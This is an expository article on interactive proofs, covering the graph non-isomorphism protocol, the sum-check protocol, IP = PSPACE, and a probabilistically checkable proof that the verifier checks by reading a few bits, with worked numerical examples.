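# How a limited checker can verify long arguments from powerful provers

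## The checker, the prover and what counts as being convinced

Interactive proofs belong to computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. An interactive proof is a conversation between a *prover* and a *verifier*. The prover has great computing power and tries to convince the verifier that a claim is true, but may be lying. The verifier has little computing power and must decide whether to accept the claim. Since the mid-1980s, theorists have asked which claims the verifier can rightly accept when it could neither find the answer alone nor read a full proof.

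In most protocols, "little computing power" means that the verifier must run in *polynomial time*. Its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of 100 symbols, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes in an instant. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰ steps on the same input, or about 40,000 years on a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. In some protocols the verifier gets far less than polynomial time.

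### A proof on paper

Suppose first that the prover simply writes a proof down and the verifier reads it. Complexity theorists treat a claim as a yes answer to a question about some input x. A standard example is satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula, can its variables take values true and false so that the whole formula comes out true? The class *P* contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves unaided. The class *NP* contains the problems whose yes answers have short proofs. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V such that

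- when the answer for x is yes, some string w of polynomial length makes V(x, w) accept;
- when the answer is no, V(x, w) rejects for every string w.

For SAT, w is a satisfying assignment, and V evaluates the formula on w. The definition does not limit how long it takes to find w.

Umans's *Lecture 14* applies the same definition to mathematical proofs. The problem is to decide, given an assertion A and a number k, whether A has a proof of length k. Each line of a formal proof can be checked mechanically, so the problem is in NP, but only because Umans deliberately writes k as a row of k ones, which makes the input as long as the proof. If k were written in ordinary digits, a 30-digit k could require a proof of at least 10²⁹ symbols, too long for a verifier to read in time polynomial in the length of its input.

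For many natural claims, the obvious proof is too long to check. One example is the claim that the first player can force a win within fifty moves in a board game with ten legal moves in every position. The obvious proof lists a reply to everything the opponent might do, which branches into roughly 10⁵⁰ lines of play. Similarly, the obvious proof that a formula has no satisfying assignment goes through all 2ⁿ assignments to its n variables, and nobody knows a proof format that is short for every such formula. The definition of NP guarantees short proofs only when the answer is yes.

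### Coins and questions

In 1985, two groups independently loosened the idea of a written proof. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff let the verifier toss coins and exchange messages with the prover, in work whose journal version is *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). László Babai devised a similar scheme, which Babai and Moran (1988) present as a game between King Arthur, who tosses coins, and the wizard Merlin, whose supernatural intellect Arthur recognises but does not trust.

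When the verifier can toss coins, a proof may leave a tiny chance of error. Babai and Moran imagine testing whether a 300-digit number is prime, with a randomised test that exposes a composite number more than half the time. If 1,000 independent runs expose nothing, then either the number is prime or an event of probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has occurred. They consider this much safer than accepting the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof then filled over 5,000 pages of journals. However, the verifier must toss the coins itself, and a third party who reads the record afterwards can't know that the tosses were fair, so this kind of proof usually can't be passed on to others as a printed one can.

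Asking questions gives a verifier no extra power unless it also tosses coins. Without coins, a prover who knows the verifier's program can predict every question, write out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over as an ordinary proof. Arora and Barak (2007) use this argument in *Computational Complexity* to show that a verifier without coins can check exactly the problems in NP. Coins make the questions unpredictable, which lets the verifier check all problems in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe to be far larger than NP.

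Since a coin-tossing verifier can be unlucky, "convinced" needs numbers. Arora and Barak use the customary ones. A problem has an interactive proof if there is a polynomial-time verifier, allowed to toss coins, with two guarantees:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, every prover, whatever its strategy, makes the verifier accept with probability at most 1/3.

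The probabilities are over the verifier's own coin flips. The verifier need not assume anything about how often provers lie, and as Goldwasser and colleagues stress, it need not know the prover's program either. It only has to trust its own coins. A soundness bound of 1/3 means that any given false claim is accepted with probability at most 1/3. This doesn't guarantee that two thirds of accepted claims are true, because if nearly all the claims offered were false, most of the accepted ones could be false too. This is one reason to make the error very small.

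### Two shuffled graphs

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives the best-known first example. A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover writes down the renumbering, so that problem is in NP. Proving that they are *not* isomorphic is harder. The obvious proof rules out every possible renumbering, and a graph with 20 points has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, of them. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for all non-isomorphic pairs, or a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, although Babai's 2016 algorithm comes fairly close to polynomial time.

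A conversation gets round this. Both parties have the graphs G₀ and G₁ in front of them, and the prover claims that they differ.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, renumbers its points at random, and sends the shuffled graph H to the prover.
2. The prover replies 0 or 1, according to which graph it thinks H came from.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply matches its coin.

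If the graphs are not isomorphic, H is isomorphic to exactly one of them, and a strong enough prover can work out which, so it answers correctly every time. If the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic, random shuffles of G₀ and G₁ have exactly the same distribution, so H carries no information about the coin. The prover is then right half the time, whatever it does. Arora and Barak compare this to a blind tasting in which someone claims they can tell Coke from Pepsi. The taster never says how the two differ, but a long run of correct answers is hard to explain unless the taster can tell them apart.

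An error of 1/2 is too large for the 1/3 threshold, so the verifier repeats the test with fresh coins and accepts only if every answer is right. Each round halves the error, so two rounds bring it to 1/4 and twenty bring it to 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Theorists don't worry much about the starting figures because the error falls exponentially while the work grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Goldreich and colleagues send all m shuffled graphs at once, so the whole proof takes two messages and errs with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ.

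Here an honest prover never fails, so the verifier can reject a claim after a single wrong answer. If a protocol accepts true claims with probability only 2/3 and false ones with probability 1/3, the verifier instead takes a majority vote over many runs. This takes more runs, about 250 by a standard estimate (Hoeffding's inequality), to reduce both error probabilities to one in a million. Any other fixed gap between the two acceptance probabilities would also work.

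Arora and Barak note that the verifier need not make any errors on true claims, since every problem with an interactive proof also has one in which the honest prover always succeeds. Removing all error on false claims, however, would limit interactive proofs to problems in NP. If a verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever its coin tosses, then a written record of one accepting conversation, including the coin tosses, is a conclusive proof.

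The graph protocol depends on the verifier's coin staying secret, because a prover who saw it could answer correctly every time even if the two graphs were isomorphic. Surprisingly, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that any interactive proof can be turned into one where the prover sees every coin as it falls, with at most two extra messages. For graphs, the new proof relies on the size of S, the set of all graphs isomorphic to G₀ or to G₁. If neither graph has any symmetry, S has n! members when the two are isomorphic and 2·n! when they are not (a small change to S handles symmetric graphs). The prover can therefore show that the graphs are not isomorphic by showing that S has the larger size. The verifier announces a random hash function, which scatters the members of S over a range of values, and a random target value, then asks for a member of S that lands on the target.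 Write p for the larger possible size of S divided by the number of values. The prover succeeds with probability at least 3p/4 if S has the larger size and at most p/2 if it has the smaller, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test enough times.

### What the prover is allowed to be

The soundness guarantee covers every prover, including ones that no physical computer could imitate. The prover is *unbounded*, meaning it may use any function from messages to replies, however long that function takes to compute. This is the strongest form of soundness because it covers any real cheat, whatever hardware or undiscovered algorithm the cheat uses. The graph protocol achieves it because a lying prover lacks information that no amount of computing can supply. In the "argument systems" of cryptography, soundness holds only against polynomial-time provers, so cheating is infeasible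 rather than impossible, and the guarantee depends on the assumption that some problem is hard.

An unbounded prover is a drawback for completeness, because a protocol that requires unlimited power from an honest prover is of little practical use. The honest prover in Goldreich and colleagues' protocol needs only polynomial time and the ability to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic. Arora and Barak observe that, in general, a prover can compute the best possible replies to any given verifier with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time. A single prover therefore can't help the verifier decide any problem outside PSPACE.

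Five classes measure how far each protocol reaches.

| Class | What it contains | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| P | problems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves | What does this circuit output on this input? |
| NP | problems whose yes answers have a short written proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check | Does this formula have a satisfying assignment? |
| MA | the same, except that the verifier may toss coins and err with small probability | Modulo a given large prime, can one choose the constants in this algebraic expression so that it always equals zero? |
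| PSPACE | problems that an algorithm solves with polynomial memory, in any amount of time | Can the first player force a win in this game of polynomially many moves? |
| NEXP | problems whose yes answers have an exponentially long written proof that a verifier can check in exponential time | Is this formula satisfiable, if it is so large that only a small circuit generating it fits on the page? |

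MA is named after Merlin and Arthur, in the order in which they move. *Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)* gives a version of the definition in which a true claim has a certificate that the verifier accepts whatever its coin flips, and for a false claim the verifier rejects every certificate with probability at least 1/2.

Each class in the table provably contains the one above it, and most of the proofs are easy. An algorithm with polynomial memory can try every certificate with every sequence of coin tosses, reusing the same memory each time, so MA lies inside PSPACE. A machine with s bits of memory can go through only about 2ˢ states before it repeats one, so a PSPACE problem takes at most exponential time. A NEXP verifier has that much time, so it can solve the problem itself and ignore the proof.

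Proofs that the classes differ are much scarcer. Theorists have proved that NP is smaller than NEXP, so at least one class in the chain from NP to NEXP must be smaller than the next, but they don't know which. They believe that P differs from NP and that NP differs from PSPACE. Babai and Moran thought MA was probably larger than NP, but most theorists today expect the two to be equal. Babai and Moran also point out that proving any two classes from NP to PSPACE different would prove that P differs from PSPACE, because if P equaled PSPACE, all these classes would equal P. The verifier could then settle every claim in PSPACE without a prover, so its need for a prover on these claims rests on the unproved conjecture that P differs from PSPACE.

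A proof that P ≠ NP does not seem close. Fortnow (2026), in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, writes that there is not even a viable approach to the P versus NP question, and that even much weaker statements, such as that no algorithm solves SAT in quadratic time, cannot yet be proved. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, a news report of October 2026, OpenAI claims that one of its models has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The report describes the hypothesis as a 1990s conjecture about how fast the time to solve certain problems must grow, on which hundreds of papers rely, and treats the refutation as unconfirmed. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, so refuting it would leave P ≠ NP open.

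An *oracle* is a black box that answers questions of some agreed kind in a single step. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes its inner workings as hidden from everyone. An oracle might stand for a solver of graph isomorphism, a database or a person's judgement. A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party gets access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is.

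Protocols that let a weak verifier check a strong prover differ mainly in whose computing power is limited, how much of the proof the verifier reads, and what assumptions are required. For a written proof in NP, only the verifier's computing power is limited, and it reads the whole proof and needs no assumption about the prover. In the graph protocol, the verifier is again the only limited party. It reads one bit per round of an argument that nobody writes out, and it has to assume that its coins are fair and that the prover cannot see them.

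## One unbounded prover: the sum-check protocol and IP = PSPACE

The graph protocol proves one special kind of claim, and for a few years after 1985 theorists found few other claims outside NP that a prover could establish interactively. In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall that most theorists expected interactive proofs to prove little more than written ones. In particular, hardly anyone thought a prover could convince a polynomial-time verifier that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Lund and colleagues showed that this was possible by finding a way to check a sum of exponentially many terms. According to Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, they announced their result by e-mail on 13 December 1989, and on 26 December Adi Shamir announced that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE.

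### Checking a sum one variable at a time

Let g be a polynomial in n variables. The prover claims that the values of g add up to a certain total over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables, the verifier can't add up that many values, but it can quickly compute g at any single point.

All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so both parties keep only the remainder after dividing by p. The sum uses only the values 0 and 1 for g's variables, but g is also defined at other values, such as 5 or 77, and the verifier uses these other points to test the prover.

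The protocol has one round per variable:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in a single variable X. If the prover is honest, this is the sum that results from writing X for x₁ and letting the other variables run over 0 and 1.
2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's degree (its highest power of X) is no larger than the degree of x₁ in g, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
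3. The verifier picks a random number r₁ from 0 to p − 1 and sends it to the prover. The polynomial's value at r₁ becomes the new claimed total, this time for the sum in which x₁ equals r₁.
4. The parties do the same for x₂, x₃ and so on. After the last round, all that remains is a claimed value for g(r₁, …, rₙ). The verifier computes g there itself and accepts if the two values match.

Each round replaces a claim about one sum with a claim about a sum half as long. For example, if g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁·x₂ + x₃ modulo 101, its values at the eight 0/1 inputs add up to 6. The prover's first message is 2X + 2, the sum of g(X, x₂, x₃) over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, which contribute 0, 1, X and X + 1.

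| Round | Claimed total | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Verifier picks | New claimed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2X + 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 10X + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 7 | 71 |
| 3 | 71 | X + 35 | 35 + 36 = 71 | 9 | 44 |

The verifier then computes g(5, 7, 9) = 5·7 + 9 = 44, which matches, and accepts. It has evaluated g only once, at a point that isn't one of the eight summed over.

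### What happens to a false total

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 7. It can't send the true polynomial 2X + 2, because 2 + 4 is not 7, so it has to send another, such as 3X + 2, which passes the check because 2 + 5 = 7. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0, where both equal 2. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the new claim is true and the prover can answer honestly from then on. After any other pick, the new claim is false and the prover has to defend it.

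If the verifier picks 5, for instance, the prover must defend a total of 17 when the true total is 12. It might send 15X + 1, which passes because its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 16, which add up to 17. The verifier then picks 7, so the claimed total becomes 106, or 5 modulo 101, while the true total is 71. The prover sends 36X + 35, which also passes because 35 + 71 = 106. The verifier picks 9, where this polynomial equals 56 modulo 101, and rejects because g(5, 7, 9) = 44.

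The prover could have changed the lucky number by telling a different lie, but there is never more than one per round. The verifier picks it with probability at most 1/101 in each of the three rounds, so the verifier accepts the false total with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%.

This argument relies on the fact that, modulo a prime p, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, because every root r contributes a factor X − r. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree on at most d points, since each agreement is a root of their difference, and they agree at a random point with probability at most d/p. The modulus has to be prime. Modulo 8, for example, X² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7). The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, as stated in lecture slides from Georgetown University, gives the same d/p bound for two different polynomials of total degree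 at most d in any number of variables.

MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) proves that if g has n variables and degree at most d in each, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most nd/p. The verifier can make this probability as small as needed by using a larger prime. Doubling the number of digits in p roughly doubles the length of the messages but squares p.

The bound would fail without the degree check. Modulo 101, the 100th power of every nonzero number is 1, so the polynomial 2X + 3 − X¹⁰⁰ equals the true polynomial 2X + 2 everywhere except at 0, where it is 3 instead of 2. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so a prover who could send it would convince the verifier of the false total unless the verifier picked 0.

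The order of the messages matters just as much. If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would pick 5, it could send 58X + 25. This polynomial passes the check for a total of 7, since 25 + 83 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. At 5 it gives 315, which reduces to the true value, 12. The verifier must therefore pick each number after the polynomial arrives. It can then reveal the number, unlike the verifier in the graph protocol, which must keep its coin secret.

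### From formulas to polynomials

The sum-check protocol is useful because *arithmetisation* translates logical formulas into polynomials. Lund and colleagues credit this technique to Babai and Fortnow and to Shamir. In Babai's version, a variable stands for itself, NOT turns a polynomial P into 1 − P, and AND multiplies two polynomials. Since "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)", OR turns P and Q into 1 − (1 − P)(1 − Q), which is P + Q − PQ. When all variables are 0 or 1, the polynomial equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The polynomial also has values at other points, but they have no logical meaning.

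Summing the polynomial over all 0/1 assignments therefore counts the satisfying ones. The example polynomial g is almost the translation of "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃", but it equals 2 when all three variables are 1. The correct polynomial, x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃, sums to 5, the number of satisfying assignments. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, the prover runs the sum-check protocol with a claimed total of 0. The prime must exceed 2ⁿ so that a nonzero count can't equal 0 modulo the prime.

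The prover's messages are short even for a formula too large to check by brute force. The polynomial's degree is at most the formula's length, so for a formula with 100 variables and length 1,000, the prover sends 100 polynomials with at most 1,001 coefficients each. With a 128-bit prime, these take about 1.6 megabytes, while the obvious proof of unsatisfiability would list about 10³⁰ assignments. The chance of accepting a false count is below 10⁻³² by the nd/p bound.

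Lund and colleagues first worked with a different sum, the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all such choices. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not, the permanent counts the ways to give each worker a different job they can do. A table with N rows has N! choices, and nobody knows a fast way to add up the products.

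Expanding along the first row turns a claim about one permanent into claims about N smaller ones, and if the large claim is false, so is at least one of the small ones. Following one of them at random would usually miss the error, and following them all would take about N! steps. Lund and colleagues merge the claims two at a time. Given claimed permanents for two tables C and D, the prover sends the permanent of C + X(D − C) as a polynomial in X. The verifier checks that the polynomial matches the claim for C at X = 0 and the claim for D at X = 1, then picks a random a and keeps only the claim about the table C + a(D − C). If either original claim was false, so is the merged one, except with probability at most N/p. After fewer than N² merges, one number is left to check, and the total error probability is below N³/p.

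The permanent is as hard to compute as any counting problem of this kind, and Seinosuke Toda proved that the ability to solve such problems is enough to solve every problem in the *polynomial hierarchy*. These problems ask whether there is an x such that for all y there is a z, and so on, with any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all". Lund and colleagues could therefore give interactive proofs for every problem in the hierarchy.

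However, their protocol needs more rounds as the input grows, whereas the graph protocol needs only two messages. This growth is probably unavoidable. Wu explains in *The sum-check protocol* that if a fixed number of rounds were enough to prove formulas unsatisfiable, every question in the hierarchy would reduce to one with only two alternating quantifiers, which theorists consider unlikely.

Lund and colleagues also note that their theorem does not relativise. Fortnow and Sipser had already constructed an oracle relative to which some claims that "no solution exists" have no interactive proof. When a formula consults a black box, the verifier has no polynomial to evaluate at values such as 5 or 77.

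### Adding quantifiers

A quantified formula puts "for all" (∀) or "there is" (∃) in front of every variable, so it is either true or false. Deciding whether it is true is the standard hard problem for PSPACE. One can also read the formula as a game between two players.

Every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a quantified formula because a claim about a long computation can be split into two claims about computations half as long. A machine gets from state A to state B in 2ᵏ steps if and only if there is a midpoint M that it reaches from A in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps and from which it reaches B in another 2ᵏ⁻¹. A single "for all" covers both halves, so the formula needs only one copy of the shorter claim. Each doubling of the running time adds about as many symbols as the machine has bits of memory, so a formula of polynomial length can describe an exponentially long computation.

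In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) extended the sum-check method to these formulas. As Babai describes the proof, "there is an x" becomes the sum of the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "for all x" becomes their product. The result is zero if the formula is false and positive if it is true. For example, the condition that two bits differ can be written as the polynomial x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal.

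- For ∀x₁∃x₂, summing over x₂ gives x₁ + (1 − x₁) = 1, and the product over x₁ is 1·1 = 1. The formula is true, because every bit has an opposite.
- For ∃x₁∀x₂, the product over x₂ is x₁(1 − x₁), and summing over x₁ gives 0 + 0 = 0. The formula is false, because no bit differs from both 0 and 1.

The verifier can again remove one variable per round. For ∀ it checks that the product of the two values matches the claim, and for ∃ it checks that their sum does.

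In the second formula, the product x₁(1 − x₁) has degree 2 in x₁, although the original polynomial had degree 1. Every "for all" multiplies two copies of the polynomial, which doubles its degree in the remaining variables. After 50 "for all" quantifiers, the degree can reach 2⁵⁰, and the prover would have to send a polynomial with about 10¹⁵ coefficients, too many for the verifier to read.

Shamir solved this by rewriting the formula so that no variable has to pass through many universal quantifiers. After each "for all", the prover and verifier add a "there is" that introduces a copy x′ of each earlier variable x, require that x′ = x, and use x′ from there on. The condition x′ = x translates to xx′ + (1 − x)(1 − x′), which is 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. The new "there is" quantifiers translate to addition, which doesn't raise the degree.

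SLMath's *IPs for PSPACE* (2021) gives an example of a formula that needs this rewriting, ∃x₁∀x₂((x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ∀x₃(x₁ ∨ x₃)), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Two universal quantifiers, ∀x₂ and ∀x₃, separate the last x₁ from ∃x₁, so the rewritten formula uses a copy of x₁ there. Babai adds that the rewriting at most squares the formula's length and keeps all degrees roughly proportional to the original length.

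The value of the whole expression can also be as large as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. The prover therefore begins by naming a prime below 2ⁿ that doesn't divide the value, with a short proof that it is prime. Such a prime exists if the formula is true, because a nonzero number of this size can't be divisible by every prime below 2ⁿ. If the formula is false, the value is 0 modulo every prime.

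Alexander Shen soon found a simpler way to keep the degree low. If x is 0 or 1, then x² = x, so replacing every higher power of x with x doesn't change the polynomial's values on bits. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, proves the theorem this way. He also translates ∃ with the rule for OR, which keeps the final value at 0 or 1 and avoids the search for a suitable prime.

The verifier can't make this replacement alone, since it holds only a claimed value at a random point, and away from 0 and 1 the value does change. Take x₁ − x₁² again. Replacing x₁² with x₁ gives 0 everywhere, but at x₁ = 5 the original polynomial is −20, or 81 modulo 101. So each reduction takes a round of its own:

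1. The verifier holds the claim that the *reduced* polynomial is 0 at 5.
2. The prover sends the unreduced polynomial, X − X².
3. The verifier reduces it by drawing a straight line through its values at 0 and 1, and checks that the line passes through 0 at X = 5.
4. The verifier picks a new random number, say 7. The claim is now that the *unreduced* polynomial is 7 − 49 = −42, or 59, at 7.

If the first claim is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial, which agrees with the true one on at most as many points as its degree.

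Katz reduces the degree of every remaining variable after each quantifier, so most of the polynomials have degree at most 2. For n variables and m clauses of three variables each, Katz bounds the total error by (3mn + n²)/p. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds and the bound is 130,000/p, which is less than 10⁻¹³ for a 64-bit prime. Like the protocol for counting, this one uses only public coins, and an honest prover never fails. Shamir's original protocol also has both properties, according to the conference version, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990).

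### Why one prover can't take the verifier further

IP, the class of all problems with an interactive proof, therefore contains PSPACE. PSPACE also contains IP, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute exactly how likely the best possible prover is to succeed. This inclusion follows from a result that Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, dates to Papadimitriou in 1983, before anyone had defined interactive proofs.

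Since any interactive proof can be converted to one with public coins, let the prover see every coin as it falls. The possible conversations form a tree, which branches at every message. Each position in the tree gets a value, the highest probability of acceptance that a prover can achieve from there:

- at the end of a conversation, the value is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects;
- where the verifier moves next, it is the average over the verifier's coin tosses;
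- where the prover moves next, it is the largest value among the possible replies.

The value at the start is the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier. Completeness guarantees that it is at least 2/3 if the claim is true, and soundness guarantees that it is at most 1/3 if the claim is false, so the value determines whether the claim is true. For the false total of 7 in the sum-check example, the value would be at most 3/101.

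The tree is exponentially large, but the algorithm never stores all of it. With 100 messages of 1,000 bits each, there could be 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ conversations. The algorithm goes through them one at a time and reuses the space from each finished branch. It stores only the current conversation, which takes about 12 kilobytes, and a running average or maximum for each of the tree's 100 levels, which together take little more than a megabyte. The search takes exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

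Together, the two halves give IP = PSPACE. To go beyond PSPACE, the verifier needs a different arrangement, such as two provers it can question separately.

### What the honest prover must compute

The theorem relies on a prover that can do far more computation than the verifier. To write its first message in the sum-check protocol, the honest prover has to add up half of all the terms at each of several values of X. For a formula of length S with n variables, the verifier takes about S·n steps and the prover about S²·2ⁿ, according to slides from Georgetown University. With 100 variables and a length of 1,000, the verifier takes roughly 100,000 steps and the prover about 10³⁶, which would take about 40 billion years on a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second.

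There is probably no polynomial-time method for the prover to add up the terms in general. An algorithm that counted satisfying assignments in polynomial time would also decide whether there are any, which would imply that P = NP.

To prove a formula unsatisfiable, the prover must do more than determine that the count of satisfying assignments is 0, because the verifier soon asks about the formula's polynomial at values other than 0 and 1. For example, the formula "x and not x" is unsatisfiable, and its polynomial x(1 − x) is 0 at both 0 and 1, but at 5 it is 81 modulo 101. A program that can only tell whether formulas are satisfiable doesn't provide such values. In 1990, Babai listed as an open question whether a prover limited to the power of the polynomial hierarchy could prove formulas unsatisfiable. The slides from Georgetown University still describe no interactive proof for this task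 in which the prover can avoid the hardest kind of counting problem.

At least for the permanent, the honest prover only needs to be able to compute permanents, because every question in the protocol of Lund and colleagues is about the permanent of some table. A user can therefore check a program that supposedly computes permanents by running the verifier with the program as the prover. The user then either gains high confidence that the answer for a given table is right or learns that the program is wrong on some table.

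For easy problems, the honest prover in Shamir's protocol does far more work than the original computation. To prove the result of a computation that uses S bits of memory, it needs at least 2 to the power S·log S steps, according to MIT, even if the computation was fast. For 100 bits of memory, that is about 2⁶⁶⁴ steps. Most of this work arises because the protocol first converts the computation into a quantified formula, whose variables include a whole memory state for every halving of the computation. Later protocols skip this conversion and apply sum-check directly to the layers of a circuit, which brings the honest prover down to polynomial time. Sum-check is still in use, and *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) surveys how to build fast provers on it for short cryptographic proofs called SNARKs.

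## Reading a few places of an encoded proof, and questioning separated provers

A verifier can also save work by reading only a few random places in a proof, if the proof is written as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP. When the claim is false, a large share of the possible spot checks of a PCP fail, whatever the prover has written. In an ordinary proof with one wrong step among a million, a random look finds the error with probability one in a million, and the verifier has to read half the proof to have an even chance of finding it.

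### Spreading an error

One simple format replaces a string of bits with a list of all the sums of those bits. The sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. A string of three bits has eight such sums, counting the empty one:

| String | none | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁+x₂ | x₁+x₃ | x₂+x₃ | x₁+x₂+x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

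The two strings differ only in their last bit, but their lists differ at four of the eight places. Any two different strings of the same length have lists that differ at exactly half the places. If the strings differ in bit i, we can pair each sum that leaves out xᵢ with the sum that adds xᵢ to it, and the lists differ at exactly one place in each pair. A checker that reads one random place can therefore tell the strings apart with probability 1/2, even if they are a million bits long and differ in a single bit.

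A dishonest prover, however, can fill the table with bits that don't encode any string, so the verifier also has to check that the table is close to a genuine encoding.

### A proof that the verifier checks by reading eleven bits

Katz uses this encoding to prove that a system of quadratic equations over bits has a solution. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is as hard as any problem in NP. Arithmetisation turns each three-variable clause of a formula into an equation of degree 3, and introducing a new variable for each product of two old ones reduces the degree to 2. Systems of degree 1 would be too easy, because linear algebra solves them in polynomial time.

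For example, the system x₁x₂ = 1, x₁ + x₂ = 1 has no solution. The first equation requires both bits to be 1, and then their sum is 0.

An honest prover with a solution a₁, …, aₙ computes all n² products aᵢaⱼ and makes a table of the sums of every selection of them. The table includes the sums of the solution's own bits, since aᵢaᵢ = aᵢ for a bit. Here π(v) is the entry for the selection v, and v + w is the selection of products in exactly one of v and w. An honest table is *linear*, meaning π(v) + π(w) = π(v + w) for all v and w, because a product in both selections counts twice on the left and cancels.

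The *linearity test* checks this equation for two random selections v and w, which takes three reads. A table is "at distance ε from linear" if making it linear requires changing at least a fraction ε of its entries. Katz proves that the test rejects such a table with probability at least ε. The proof compares π with every linear table L. Let c(L) be the fraction of places where π and L agree minus the fraction where they disagree.

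- The test accepts with probability exactly ½ + ½·Σ c(L)³, where the sum runs over all linear tables.
- The squares c(L)² add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(L).
- The nearest linear table disagrees with π at a fraction ε of the places, so the largest c(L) is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε.

The test therefore accepts with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − 2ε) = 1 − ε. It rejects nearly linear tables more often than this bound guarantees, because it rejects whenever exactly one of the three entries is wrong. That happens with probability at least 3ε(1 − 2ε), or nearly 3% for a table with 1% of its entries wrong.

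A test with so few reads cannot show that a table is exactly linear, because it would almost certainly miss a single altered entry. The verifier therefore only tests whether the table differs from some linear table f in at most 1/48 of its entries. Only one f can be this close, because two different linear tables differ in half of their entries.

The few wrong entries could be the ones the verifier needs to read next. *Self-correction* avoids this problem. To learn f(v), the verifier picks a random selection r, reads π(r) and π(r + v), and adds them. Each of these two places is uniformly random on its own, so each entry is wrong with probability at most 1/48. The sum is therefore correct with probability at least 23/24 for any v.

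A linear table may still not encode any assignment to the variables. It gives a bit λᵢⱼ for each product xᵢxⱼ, but nothing so far forces λᵢⱼ to equal λᵢᵢ·λⱼⱼ. In the example, a prover can set λ₁₁ = 1, λ₂₂ = 0, λ₁₂ = 1 and λ₂₁ = 0. These bits correspond to x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₁x₂ = 1, which satisfies both equations but is impossible.

In the *consistency test*, the verifier picks two random n-bit strings, x and y. It uses self-correction to obtain the sum of all λᵢᵢxᵢ, the sum of all λⱼⱼyⱼ and the sum of all λᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ, and checks that the product of the first two equals the third. Each sum takes two reads. For an inconsistent table, the product and the third sum differ with probability at least 1/4. In the example they differ by x₁y₂, which is 1 a quarter of the time. The chance that at least one of the six entries read is wrong is at most 6/48, so the test rejects an inconsistent table with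 probability at least 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

Finally, the *equation test* checks whether the bits λ₁₁, …, λₙₙ solve the system. Checking every equation would take too many reads, so the verifier adds up a random subset of the equations and checks only the sum. If some equation fails, adding it to the subset or removing it changes whether the sum holds, so the sum fails with probability 1/2. The left side of the sum is a sum of products, so the table has an entry for it, which self-correction obtains with two reads.

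| Test | Bits read | Tables it catches | Probability of rejection, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 3 | distance 1/48 or more from linear | 1/48 |
| Consistency | 6 | nearly linear, but the products don't match the bits | 1/8 |
| Equation | 2 | nearly linear and consistent, but the bits aren't a solution | 11/24 |

If the system has no solution, every table falls into one of these three categories, so the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/48. An honest table always passes. Repeating the tests 657 times brings the error below one in a million, and the verifier then reads 7,227 bits, even if the system has a million variables.

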